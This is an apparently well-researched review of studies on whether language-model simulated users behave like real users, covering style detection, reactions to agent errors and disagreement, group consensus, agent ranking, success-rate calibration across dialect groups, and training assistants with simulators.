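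The first attempts to close the gap used prompts. One was a single line asking for about 12 words and no pleasantries. Another came from an automatic search, in which a model proposed changes to the prompt and a program kept only those that didn't worsen the simulator's style on a separate set of conversations. The search brought the average message down to 11.0 words. But 39% of the messages were polite, compared with 12% of the real ones and 21% before the search, and none were very short. The one-line prompt matched the average style better than the search did, yet the classifier detected its messages more easily. No prompt brought the classifier's AUC below about 0.85, not even one with examples of real terse messages.

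Then they changed the weights of Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, as follows:

1. Train the model on real users' messages.
2. Have it write several candidate messages at each point in a conversation.
3. Keep the candidates that a classifier rates most human.
4. Train the model on those, then update the classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for four rounds.

This worked, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first step, ordinary training on real messages, which alone lowered the AUC to 0.45. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 during the rounds with the classifier, which added nothing that this test could detect. The starting model was also an assistant, so in this setting a fairly small amount of training was enough to hide its assistant habits.

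The test uses only 82 held-out turns, with two simulated messages for each, so the AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. A classifier trained on so few messages will also miss subtle differences. To check that the classifier wasn't simply weak, Zerhoudi and colleagues added a little politeness to real messages, and a second classifier picked out the altered messages almost perfectly. But both classifiers missed the trained model's narrower vocabulary, with 54% of its word pairs distinct compared with 84% for real users.

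The simulators in the prompting half of the experiment all ran on models with downloadable weights, which is a more important limitation for this dispute. The AUC of 0.85 is therefore a limit for those models and the prompts that the researchers tried. It may not hold for the strongest closed models, which make much better use of a profile than GPT-4o did.

### Whether the remaining differences matter

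Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured what happens when the simulated messages go into a search engine. This answers an objection that a defender of prompting could raise even after accepting the evidence above, that a classifier reacts to any difference, including dashes and greetings that don't affect search results.

The metric was nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when relevant passages appear near the top of the results. On 116 turns from the 2024 collection, real users' messages scored only 0.016. The table shows how much each simulator overestimated this score.

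| Source of the query | Average words | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 28 | +0.136 |
| Default, cut to a realistic length | 11 | +0.071 |
| Prompt asking for terse messages | 9 | +0.087 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | +0.014 |

The terse prompt produced the shortest queries and still gave a large overestimate, so length isn't the whole problem. Only the fine-tuned simulator's error was small enough to be due to chance. On turns where the real user's message found nothing relevant, the default simulator's query found something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14% of the time. A developer who required a score of 0.05 before launch would have approved the system because it scored about 0.15 with the default simulator, but real users would have got almost nothing from it.

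This is probably because people in the middle of a conversation leave out what they have already said, while a model asked for a short message still tends to name the subject, which a keyword search needs. The search engine here used only the latest message, but many conversational systems first rewrite that message using the earlier ones. Such a system would fail less often with real users, so the simulator's advantage over them would probably shrink. In 41 turns of the 2023 collection, real users' messages did somewhat better than the simulator's, so there was no overestimate. The "real" messages also came from the organisers of the research competition, so the gap for ordinary searchers is unknown.

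Even so, this is a difference in substance, and matching the average length did not remove it. A high AUC is therefore hard to dismiss without checking what produces it.

### From wording to decisions

Training a model to sound like a user doesn't necessarily make it decide like one. *TRACER* shows this with customer-service chats from a mobile app, in which merchants try to persuade customers to leave their contact details. In the test set, 51.2% of real customers left them.

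Models prompted to play the customer varied widely in how often they left contact details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5.8% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.8% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in 79.7%. No general-purpose model correctly predicted more than 58.4% of individual customers' decisions, while always guessing "yes" would have been right about half the time.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,040 real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read each conversation in full and added to every customer message a reason and a score for how interested the customer seemed. Qwen learned to produce the message, the reason and the score. After this stage of training, it sounded much more human. Annotators could identify it in only 61.8% of pairs, whereas they had almost always identified the general-purpose models. But it left its contact details in 12.2% of conversations, which was further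 from the real customers' rate than most of the prompted models were.

A second stage of training corrected that. The model held whole conversations with a fixed assistant, and the training rewarded it for ending with the same level of interest as the real customer and for reaching that level by a similar path, even if it took more or fewer turns. The finished simulator, TRACER-7B, left its details 50.5% of the time and predicted 79.2% of individual decisions correctly. Annotators could not tell this version from a real customer.

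The comparison with prompted models is unfair, because the second stage rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, while the prompts left out the fact that about half of customers say yes. Including that figure, or a few past conversations and their outcomes, would have made the comparison fairer and might well have corrected the overall rate. Getting individual decisions right is harder, and the trained model's lead of more than 20 points there is too large for the missing figure to explain.

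Training a simulator's weights doesn't guarantee that the gap will close either. A simulator trained on the same data with HumanLM, another training method, left contact details in only 13.2% of conversations. What the training rewards seems to matter as much as whether the simulator is trained at all.

### Outside the training data

The main objection to trained simulators is that they may work only in the settings their training data came from. The τ-bench results of Zhou and colleagues support this objection. UserLM-8b and three other specialised models, none of which had trained on customers like those in τ-bench, all scored well below the best prompted model on the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues kept their own participants' conversations for testing rather than training a model on them, and they suggest collecting a separate set for training.

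Later results are more encouraging. On 1,000 conversations from financial customer service, which it had never seen, TRACER-7B predicted how the conversation ended 8.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest other simulator. Finance was a real change of subject for the model, although the test was still limited to customer service.

*MIMESIS* describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary chats, people's own accounts of why they sent each message, and a wide range of simulation tasks. The researchers report that it beat three frontier models on the User-Sim Index, where the earlier specialised models had done badly. When their trained simulators played τ-bench's customers, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with people, compared with errors of 19 to 21 points for the frontier models. The same doubt applies about which agent produced the human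 figure. But the older models seem to have failed on τ-bench because of how their developers trained them, not because of training as such.

This model was trained on material related to both τ-bench and the broader tests. Its training included customer-support scenarios covering 13 realistic user habits, such as changing the requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question. It also included the tasks behind the 23-test index that OdysSim introduced. The model scored 65.7 on that index, against 64.9 for Claude Opus 5, with most of its lead coming from conversation (75.1 against 57.4). Despite that training, prompted frontier models did better at simulating social situations (70.9 for GPT-5.5 against 66.4) and at playing characters (64.6 for Claude Opus 5 against 61.1). A developer who has logs from users like those they want to simulate has good reason to train on them.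 Without such logs, a strong model with profiles of real people is a reasonable choice, provided that the developer checks it against at least some real conversations.

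## Whether simulated users react as real users do

Developers can check a simulator against real conversations by comparing overall rates, such as the share of messages that contain a complaint. These rates are easy to count and can be estimated from relatively few conversations. But what users do depends on what the agent has just done, so some researchers argue that a simulated user must also respond to the agent's actions as real users do.

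Suppose the lamp shop collects 1,000 messages from real customers and 1,000 from simulated ones. In each set, 200 messages come just after the agent makes an error.

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints after an error (200 messages) | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Complaints after a correct reply (800 messages) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) |
| All complaints (1,000 messages) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

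This simulator's customers complain as often overall as real customers do, but their complaint rate is the same whatever the agent does. For complaints, the simulator therefore has perfect marginal fidelity and no conditional fidelity. The error-reaction score that Zhou and colleagues used on τ-bench would not distinguish the two.

Matching the overall rate is enough if the shop only wants to know how many complaints its current agent will get, but not if the shop changes the agent. If a new version makes half as many errors, complaints from real customers should fall from 10% of messages to about 6%, but complaints from simulated customers will stay at 10%, so the shop will see no improvement.

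In simulated social science experiments, Li and Ji (2026, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*) found that how closely models matched the statistics of people's answers was only weakly related to how accurately they estimated an experiment's effect. Improving the match could make the estimate less accurate.

### Customers who don't buy

Most tests of simulated customers use people who are playing a role and have no real decision to make. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents in China who were considering a matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

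Chen picked up to three points in each conversation, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, a model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the customer (a parent), and wrote the customer's next message. Another model assigned each real and simulated message to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one, so a positive number means the simulated customer was more interested than the real one.

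| Simulator | Conversations | Bias, non-buyers | Bias, buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 374 | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | 200 | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude showed much too much interest when it played people who never bought. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered the purchase in 21.9%, while simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% and considered it in 40.1%. At one point a real parent wrote "Busy", and the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a different model family, made the same mistake to about the same degree.

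Chen then told Claude that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The overall bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought the problem was solved. But the difference between non-buyers and buyers fell only from 0.304 to 0.285. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not which customers should lose interest.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because a simulator can't predict with certainty who will buy. Suppose ten customers have had identical conversations so far, and five are about to say yes and five no. A perfect simulator would answer yes half the time. It would seem too reluctant compared with the buyers and too keen compared with the non-buyers, even though its rate of yes answers was correct.

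The instructed simulator shows this pattern. It is slightly too keen for non-buyers, slightly too reluctant for buyers and nearly right on average. Some of the remaining 0.285 is therefore unavoidable, but the study gives no way to tell how much. The same problem affects Chen's finding that the difference for the ordinary simulator grew from 0.05 early in the conversation to 0.71 near the end. A customer's last messages reveal the most about the decision, so even a perfect simulator would show some growth. The replication with DeepSeek shows that the result isn't peculiar to one model, but it doesn't address this problem. A better baseline would be the difference measured for people asked to write the next message from the same history.

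Chen's results grouped by the agent's previous action are more convincing, because the simulator could see that action too. After a sales pitch, real customers were considering the purchase in 45.3% of their messages and simulated ones in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pushed for a decision, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated ones 10.7%. These figures are for the ordinary prompt only, so it is unknown whether telling the simulator it could lose interest would have brought its reactions closer to those of real customers.

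Each comparison requires a message from the real customer, so the study leaves out customers who had already gone silent. It therefore doesn't measure walking away itself, despite its title.

### Disagreeing with the assistant

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges or endorses a position they have stated. Huang searched WildChat for conversations where this clearly happened, then had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message given the same conversation. A judge model labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were real. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

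In 1,777 conversations with both a real and a simulated reply, real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, so its pushback rate didn't depend on whether the assistant agreed with it.

The result depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said the assistant had misunderstood the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. If all of these messages counted as pushback, Luna would react to a challenge about as strongly as people do. Huang had Claude read 40 of them, and about half looked like insisting in different words. If 30 to 50% of them count as pushback, Luna's reaction is 5 to 8 percentage points weaker than real users', instead of 12.

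Whether the assistant was right did affect Luna. The table shows the percentage of replies that pushed back. An assistant that endorses the user's position is wrong if that position is wrong.

| | Challenge, assistant right | Challenge, assistant wrong | Endorsement, assistant right | Endorsement, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 19.3 | 23.8 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.1 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 58.1 |
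| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 62 | 18 | 51 |

In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, simulating that user, instead corrected the mistake and replied that the argument relied on an artefact of the coordinate system.

This finding is more robust than the one about challenges, because it holds even if every claim of being misunderstood counts as pushback. Its main weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol, which is from the same family as Luna, judged whether the assistant was right. When Claude Opus 5.5 made that judgment for a sample of the challenges, Luna's pushback still doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 25% to 50%, but real users' pushback also nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%. The contrast between people and Luna is therefore clearest for endorsements, which Huang did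 not recheck with Claude.

Other models reacted more to disagreement. In a smaller set of 200 conversations, real users pushed back after 21.2% of challenges and 9.4% of endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% and 23.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 after 50.0% and 33.0%. Huang regards these two models' reactions as close to those of real users because the gap between the two rates is similar in percentage points. However, real users pushed back more than twice as often after a challenge as after an endorsement, and neither Opus nor Sonnet did. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, had rates closer to those of real users, at 13.5% and 7.1%. The sample is too small to say whether Haiku reacted more like real users than Luna did.

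Huang also tried to correct Luna with real examples, as Hong and colleagues did with a Chinese assistant's users. Showing Luna how people had replied to similar challenges or endorsements brought its overall pushback rate closer to theirs, but it still pushed back about equally after both. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to pay attention to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. Its pushback against wrong endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but pushback against wrong challenges hardly changed (53.7% to 52.0%). The prompt apparently stopped Luna from correcting some of its own character's mistakes, but not from checking the assistant's facts.

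### A deliberately bad assistant

In the studies by Chen and Huang, the simulator wrote one message at a time in a conversation that a real person had started. Google's *ConvApparel* had simulators hold whole shopping conversations and controlled how well the assistant behaved. The researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes as they normally would, and randomly sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, volunteered irrelevant facts and searched with incomplete product information. Participants reported frustration at a rate of 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

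The researchers built three simulators on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also saw three similar real conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. For the main test, the examples and training data came only from users of the good assistant, and the simulators then talked to the bad one. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the simulators and real users of the bad assistant, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for no overlap.

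| Behaviour | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words typed | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Criticising a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

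The fine-tuned simulator was closest to people on eight of the eleven measures in the full comparison. The researchers write that the simulator given examples was closest on eight, but their figures show that it was the fine-tuned one. Google's summary of *ConvApparel* describes the prompted simulator as "unnaturally polite and patient", although its prompt gave it the option to leave if it became annoyed.

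These distances don't prove that the fine-tuned simulator reacted to the bad assistant, because a simulator that resembled people more in general would also score better. The researchers' charts are more direct evidence. With the bad assistant, both simulators that used real data showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did.

The smaller differences in the table may be partly chance. A version fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants did worse with the bad assistant on eight of the eleven measures, which makes little sense if the measurements are precise. The error in conversation length is too large to dismiss as chance, since two groups of real people differed by only 0.033 on that measure when they used the good assistant.

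Frustration is especially hard to compare. A model's ratings of how frustrated participants seemed correlated at only 0.17 with the participants' own reports, and human observers did no better, at 0.12. People evidently keep much of their frustration to themselves, so a simulated user who complains every time the assistant fails could be as unrealistic as one who never complains.

### Whether larger models react better

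*ConvApparel* compares ways of building a simulator, not models of different sizes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators of different sizes by checking whether they criticise the assistant at the same moments as real WildChat users. The test set has 9,484 user messages, including 3,464 criticisms. The F1 score is high if a simulator criticises where the real user did and not elsewhere. The style score compares ten averages, such as message length and vocabulary, with those of real users. A style score of 1 is a perfect match.

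| Model | Prompted, F1 | Prompted, style | Trained on users' messages, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 57.3 | 0.59 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 67.1 | 0.51 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 72.4 | 0.51 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0 | 0.64 | – |

The larger prompted Gemma models chose better moments to criticise than the smaller ones did, although their style was less human. A study that measured only style would have missed this advantage. Training removed most of it, since the trained 4B model did about as well as the prompted 27B model.

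The scores may be too high for two reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the real messages and judged the simulated ones, which may have favoured the users it simulated itself. The Gemma models' timing also looks suspiciously accurate, since over 90% of their criticisms came where the real user had criticised too. Each simulator received a summary of the user's goal that Gemini had written from the conversation, which may have hinted at what the user would object to. When the researchers trained another version of the 12B simulator without these summaries, its F1 fell from 73.0 to 64.8.

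Results for a second model family, Qwen2.5, give less support to the idea that larger models react more like real users. The F1 of the prompted models rose from 28.1 at 3B to 50.0 at 14B, but mostly because the larger models criticised more often. Only about 40% of the Qwen models' criticisms matched a real one, and criticising at random times would have achieved 37%.

### Playing someone who is wrong or silent

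Luna corrected its own character, which suggests that a better reasoner may have more trouble playing someone who is mistaken. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tests this more directly. In the original discussions, groups of people saw four cards and had to choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. Before the discussion, only 11% of participants made the right choice, which is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers.

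Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with one simulated participant for each real one. Each simulated participant began with the real person's first answer and didn't receive the solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played all the participants, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode. The table shows the percentage of groups that reached full consensus, meaning that all members gave the same final answer, right or wrong.

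| Instruction | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Defend the starting answer | 81.7 | 96.0 |
| Defend it, with a reminder every turn | 86.0 | 96.0 |

The human consensus rate is 24.0% if people who never spoke keep their last recorded answer, and 52.0% if only submitted answers count. The fairest comparison probably uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. There, 51.1% of the human groups reached consensus, compared with 85.2% in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode when the simulated participants received the reminder.

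In reasoning mode, the model evidently solved the puzzle instead of simulating a person, so its participants were less likely to stay with a wrong answer. With the reminder, only 17.1% of them kept their starting answer throughout, compared with 34.6% in chat mode. By the end, 85% had the right answer, compared with 58% in chat mode and 33% of the real people. Persuasion doesn't explain much of this. When Shao hid the other participants' messages, 91% of the groups in reasoning mode still ended in agreement, always on the right answer, while consensus in chat mode fell to 31%.

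The model could still be wrong. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which kept the logic but removed the familiar answer. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still reached consensus, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. So the model failed more at reproducing people's disagreement than at reproducing their mistakes.

Shao warns against treating the two modes as a weaker and a stronger model, because they also differ in other settings. On the one puzzle tested, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from another family, reached consensus in 65.7% of groups, which is closer to the human rate however it is counted, but this is only one model. In a much smaller test with 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, simulated participants kept their original opinions more than the students did. Reasoning may therefore make simulations less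 faithful mainly when a question has a correct answer that the model can find.

Some researchers see a conflict between finding the best move and behaving like a range of fallible people. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), a study of simulated negotiations, calls a model that does the first a "solver" and one that does the second a "sampler". With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V3.2 softened its position in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice. The researchers conclude that this variety made the model look like a better sampler than it was. On SimBench, longer reasoning also didn't consistently improve predictions of people's answers.

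Silence seems to be a separate problem. About 20% of the people in Shao's groups never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the simulated participants in both modes, even though they were free to pass. Since the reasoning mode was no worse, a more likely cause is that developers train assistants to answer every message. Chen suggests adding a separate model that tracks a customer's willingness to continue and limits how cooperative the simulator can be, but hasn't tested this.

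## Whether unfaithful simulated users lead to wrong conclusions

Whether it matters that simulated users are too polite, too thorough and too easy to serve depends on what a developer uses them for. One developer may only want to know which of two agents is better, another may want to estimate what share of customers an agent will satisfy, and a third may want to train an assistant on simulated conversations.

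Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, write these aims as separate conditions. Let M(A,U) be agent A's performance with real users and M(A,U\*) its performance with simulated ones. To rank agents A and B, a simulator only has to preserve their order:

M(A,U) < M(B,U) ⟹ M(A,U\*) < M(B,U\*)

Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. A simulator that puts them at 5% and 80% ranks them correctly, as does one that puts them at 15% and 25%, but only the second gives a usable estimate. For estimation, Bernard and Balog require an agent's measured performance with simulated users to be close to its performance with real users, |M(A,U) − M(A,U\*)| ≤ ε, where ε is the error the developer can tolerate. For training, they want the simulated user to do what real users would do in the same situation,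 because the agent learns from those reactions.

They also checked whether simulators that behaved more like a reference group of users predicted an agent's success with that group more accurately. In six of ten comparisons, the simulators' rankings on these two measures were negatively correlated. This shows that the two aims can conflict, but not how often they do, because the "real" users' successes came from a formula with invented settings for patience and attitude.

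The lamp shop example shows when an unfaithful simulator still ranks agents correctly. The shop's simulated customers never open with a fragment and usually send a full, polite request. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the shop's original agent (A) and two possible replacements (B and C).

| | Fragment | Partial | Full | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
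| Agent A | 50 | 70 | 90 | 64 | 88 |
| Agent B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 54 | 78 |
| Agent C | 70 | 75 | 85 | 74.5 | 84 |

The simulator correctly ranks A above B, which is 10 points worse with every kind of customer. But it also ranks A above C, although C would serve the shop's real customers much better. C's advantage is with fragments, which the simulated customers never send.

### Ranking assistants

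*SimulatorArena* provides the best evidence that a simulator can rank assistants without being realistic. The researchers paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, in which they got tutoring on a maths problem or wrote a document such as an email or story. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

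The researchers tried a plain prompt and several user profiles, covering traits such as message length, how often the user asks for clarification, and what the user already knows. They measured agreement with people's ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their main results split each assistant's conversations by difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups in all, but they also report correlations across the nine assistants without this split.

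| Simulator | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Best profile | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

For tutoring, the plain simulator ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did, with an error equivalent to two pairs of adjacent assistants swapping places. Its messages averaged 90 words, while people's averaged 16, so a large error in style barely affected the ranking.

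The 0.22 for documents is weak evidence of failure, because the human ranking was probably unreliable too. People gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, based on 51 conversations each, and they ranked the small Llama 3.1 8B above GPT-4o. The Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the differences, was 0.92 for the same simulator, probably because both the people and the simulator rated Phi-3 Medium much lower than the rest. A simulator can evidently identify a bad assistant, but this experiment had too little data to rank the good ones.

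Greater realism didn't reliably improve the ranking. In tutoring, a model judge had the most trouble telling simulated users from people when the simulator had a writing-style profile and a limit on message length. That simulator's correlation with human ratings across the 27 groups was only 0.63. The simulator with the highest correlation, 0.77, was easier to tell from a person.

Stronger models weren't clearly better at ranking either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in tutoring (0.65 against 0.72) but better with documents (0.71 against 0.60). With only 27 groups, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

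Some of the remaining disagreement with people comes from the rater. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents, so the best simulator's 0.77 in tutoring leaves little room for improvement.

The benefit of profiles may be overstated because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation. If a bad tutor frustrated someone, the profile could describe a frustrated person, who would then bring that frustration to the same tutor in the simulation. The researchers later avoided this problem by using the same profiles to compare 18 assistants, but they had no human ratings to check the resulting ranking against. In the document task, 17 of the 18 got average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, too narrow a range to support fine distinctions.

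### A simulator that favours one agent

An error that affects all agents equally doesn't change their ranking, but a simulator may also favor some agents over others. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing quality checks would detect such faults. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play the users. Then they sabotaged the simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, giving it a different goal, or having it excuse one particular agent's mistakes.

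They ran four existing sets of quality measures on the results and counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in the set reliably fell. The sets adapted from *SimulatorArena* and *SWE-Together* each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. The set adapted from the τ-bench study with 451 people detected none. None of the four sets detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some combined scores went up when simulated users approved broken work.

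The τ-bench measures were designed for customer service, so this isn't quite a fair test of them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also propose measures that detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence because they designed the faults too. Still, the missed favouritism is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a simulator's general quality score. A developer could check for favouritism by having people talk to each agent and comparing the simulator's error across agents.

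The same researchers compared six working simulators on 351 real sessions. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked the agents closest to a reference ranking, while their own profile-based simulator imitated real users most faithfully, both as a group and individually. This supports the idea that a simulator's ability to rank agents is partly separate from its ability to imitate users.

### Estimating a success rate

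Estimating how often an agent will succeed is harder than ranking, because an error shared by all agents no longer cancels out. If the simulated customers of each kind are as easy to serve as real ones of that kind, the error can't be larger than

TVD(P,Q) × (highest success rate − lowest success rate)

where the success rates are those for the different kinds of customer. For the shop's original agent, this is 0.70 × (0.90 − 0.50), or 28 percentage points, and the actual error is 24. An agent that served every kind of customer equally well would have no error at all, however unrepresentative the simulated customers were. The agents most likely to get a misleading score are therefore those whose success depends heavily on how the customer writes.

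Seshadri and colleagues measured how much the agent's score depends on which model simulates the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks three times with each simulator.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 |

Two developers who tested the same agent with different simulated users could report results 9 points apart. If they tested different agents, a gap that size could easily reverse the comparison. The agent scored higher when the newer Claude model simulated the user than when the older one did. The newer model may play an easier customer, although the researchers point out that newer models may also have seen τ-bench in training. People didn't attempt all 115 tasks, so the table can't show which figure is closest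 to the agent's score with real users.

On the 18 tasks that American participants attempted, the simulated success rate was too low for the hardest tasks and too high for moderately hard ones. Other comparisons found errors mostly in one direction. For example, most general-purpose simulators inflated success rates in the larger τ-bench study, and AutoSim's search results were too favorable.

A simulator can also mislead a developer about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, for instance because the customer misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who saw only the simulated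 failures might work on the agent's accuracy and neglect how it handles a confused customer.

### Different people, different errors

A single simulated success rate can be about right for one group and badly wrong for another. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect used by many Black Americans. The table compares the agent's success rate with each group to its 50% success rate with simulated customers, and gives the calibration error in percentage points.

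| Age | Standard English, success (%) | Standard English, error | AAVE, success (%) | AAVE, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6 | 11.7 | 39.4 | 20.3 |

Overall, the simulator's estimate of a 50% success rate was almost exactly right for Standard English speakers and more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. Because the two groups' success rates were 11.2 points apart, any single estimate would be at least 5.6 points off for one of them. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% of those with Standard English speakers.

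The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But because of how they recruited people, they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The figures for the oldest AAVE speakers come from only 22 people.

The study's comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, and these differences were not statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points. Each country had only about 40 participants, who did four tasks each, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 7 points by chance. The two American dialect groups were much larger when all ages were combined, so the 8.6-point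 gap between them is less likely to be due to chance.

Changing the prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the simulator to limit its politeness reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

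In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level when the simulator became less polite. They treat this as part of the evidence that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but many of the tasks would probably have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same. If an agent passes a task half the time, two batches of five attempts will give different numbers of passes about three times in four.

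### Training an assistant

A simulator's faults matter more when it is used for training, because they can shape how the assistant treats real people. Researchers have long judged simulators by the systems they help to train. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), for example, people talked to and rated dialogue systems trained with different simulators.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with language models. They started with the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained a separate copy with each of four simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

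- a model prompted to play a user from the first message
- the same, but with each conversation's first message taken from a real WildChat user
- the same again, with a randomly chosen character, such as an impatient user or a careless typist
- a model trained on real users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, which also began each conversation with a real first message

The simulated user was given the goal of the conversation, but the assistant wasn't. After at most five exchanges, two other models rated how well the assistant had served that goal on a scale from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to score higher. Each copy went through roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, with the same scoring rules, judges and training method.

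Then 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator vs. original assistant | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained simulator vs. original assistant | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
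| Trained simulator vs. prompted simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Practice over 100,000 conversations with a prompted simulator produced no improvement that people could detect, while the same amount of practice with a trained simulator produced a modest improvement. This is the clearest evidence that an unfaithful simulator can waste a developer's effort.

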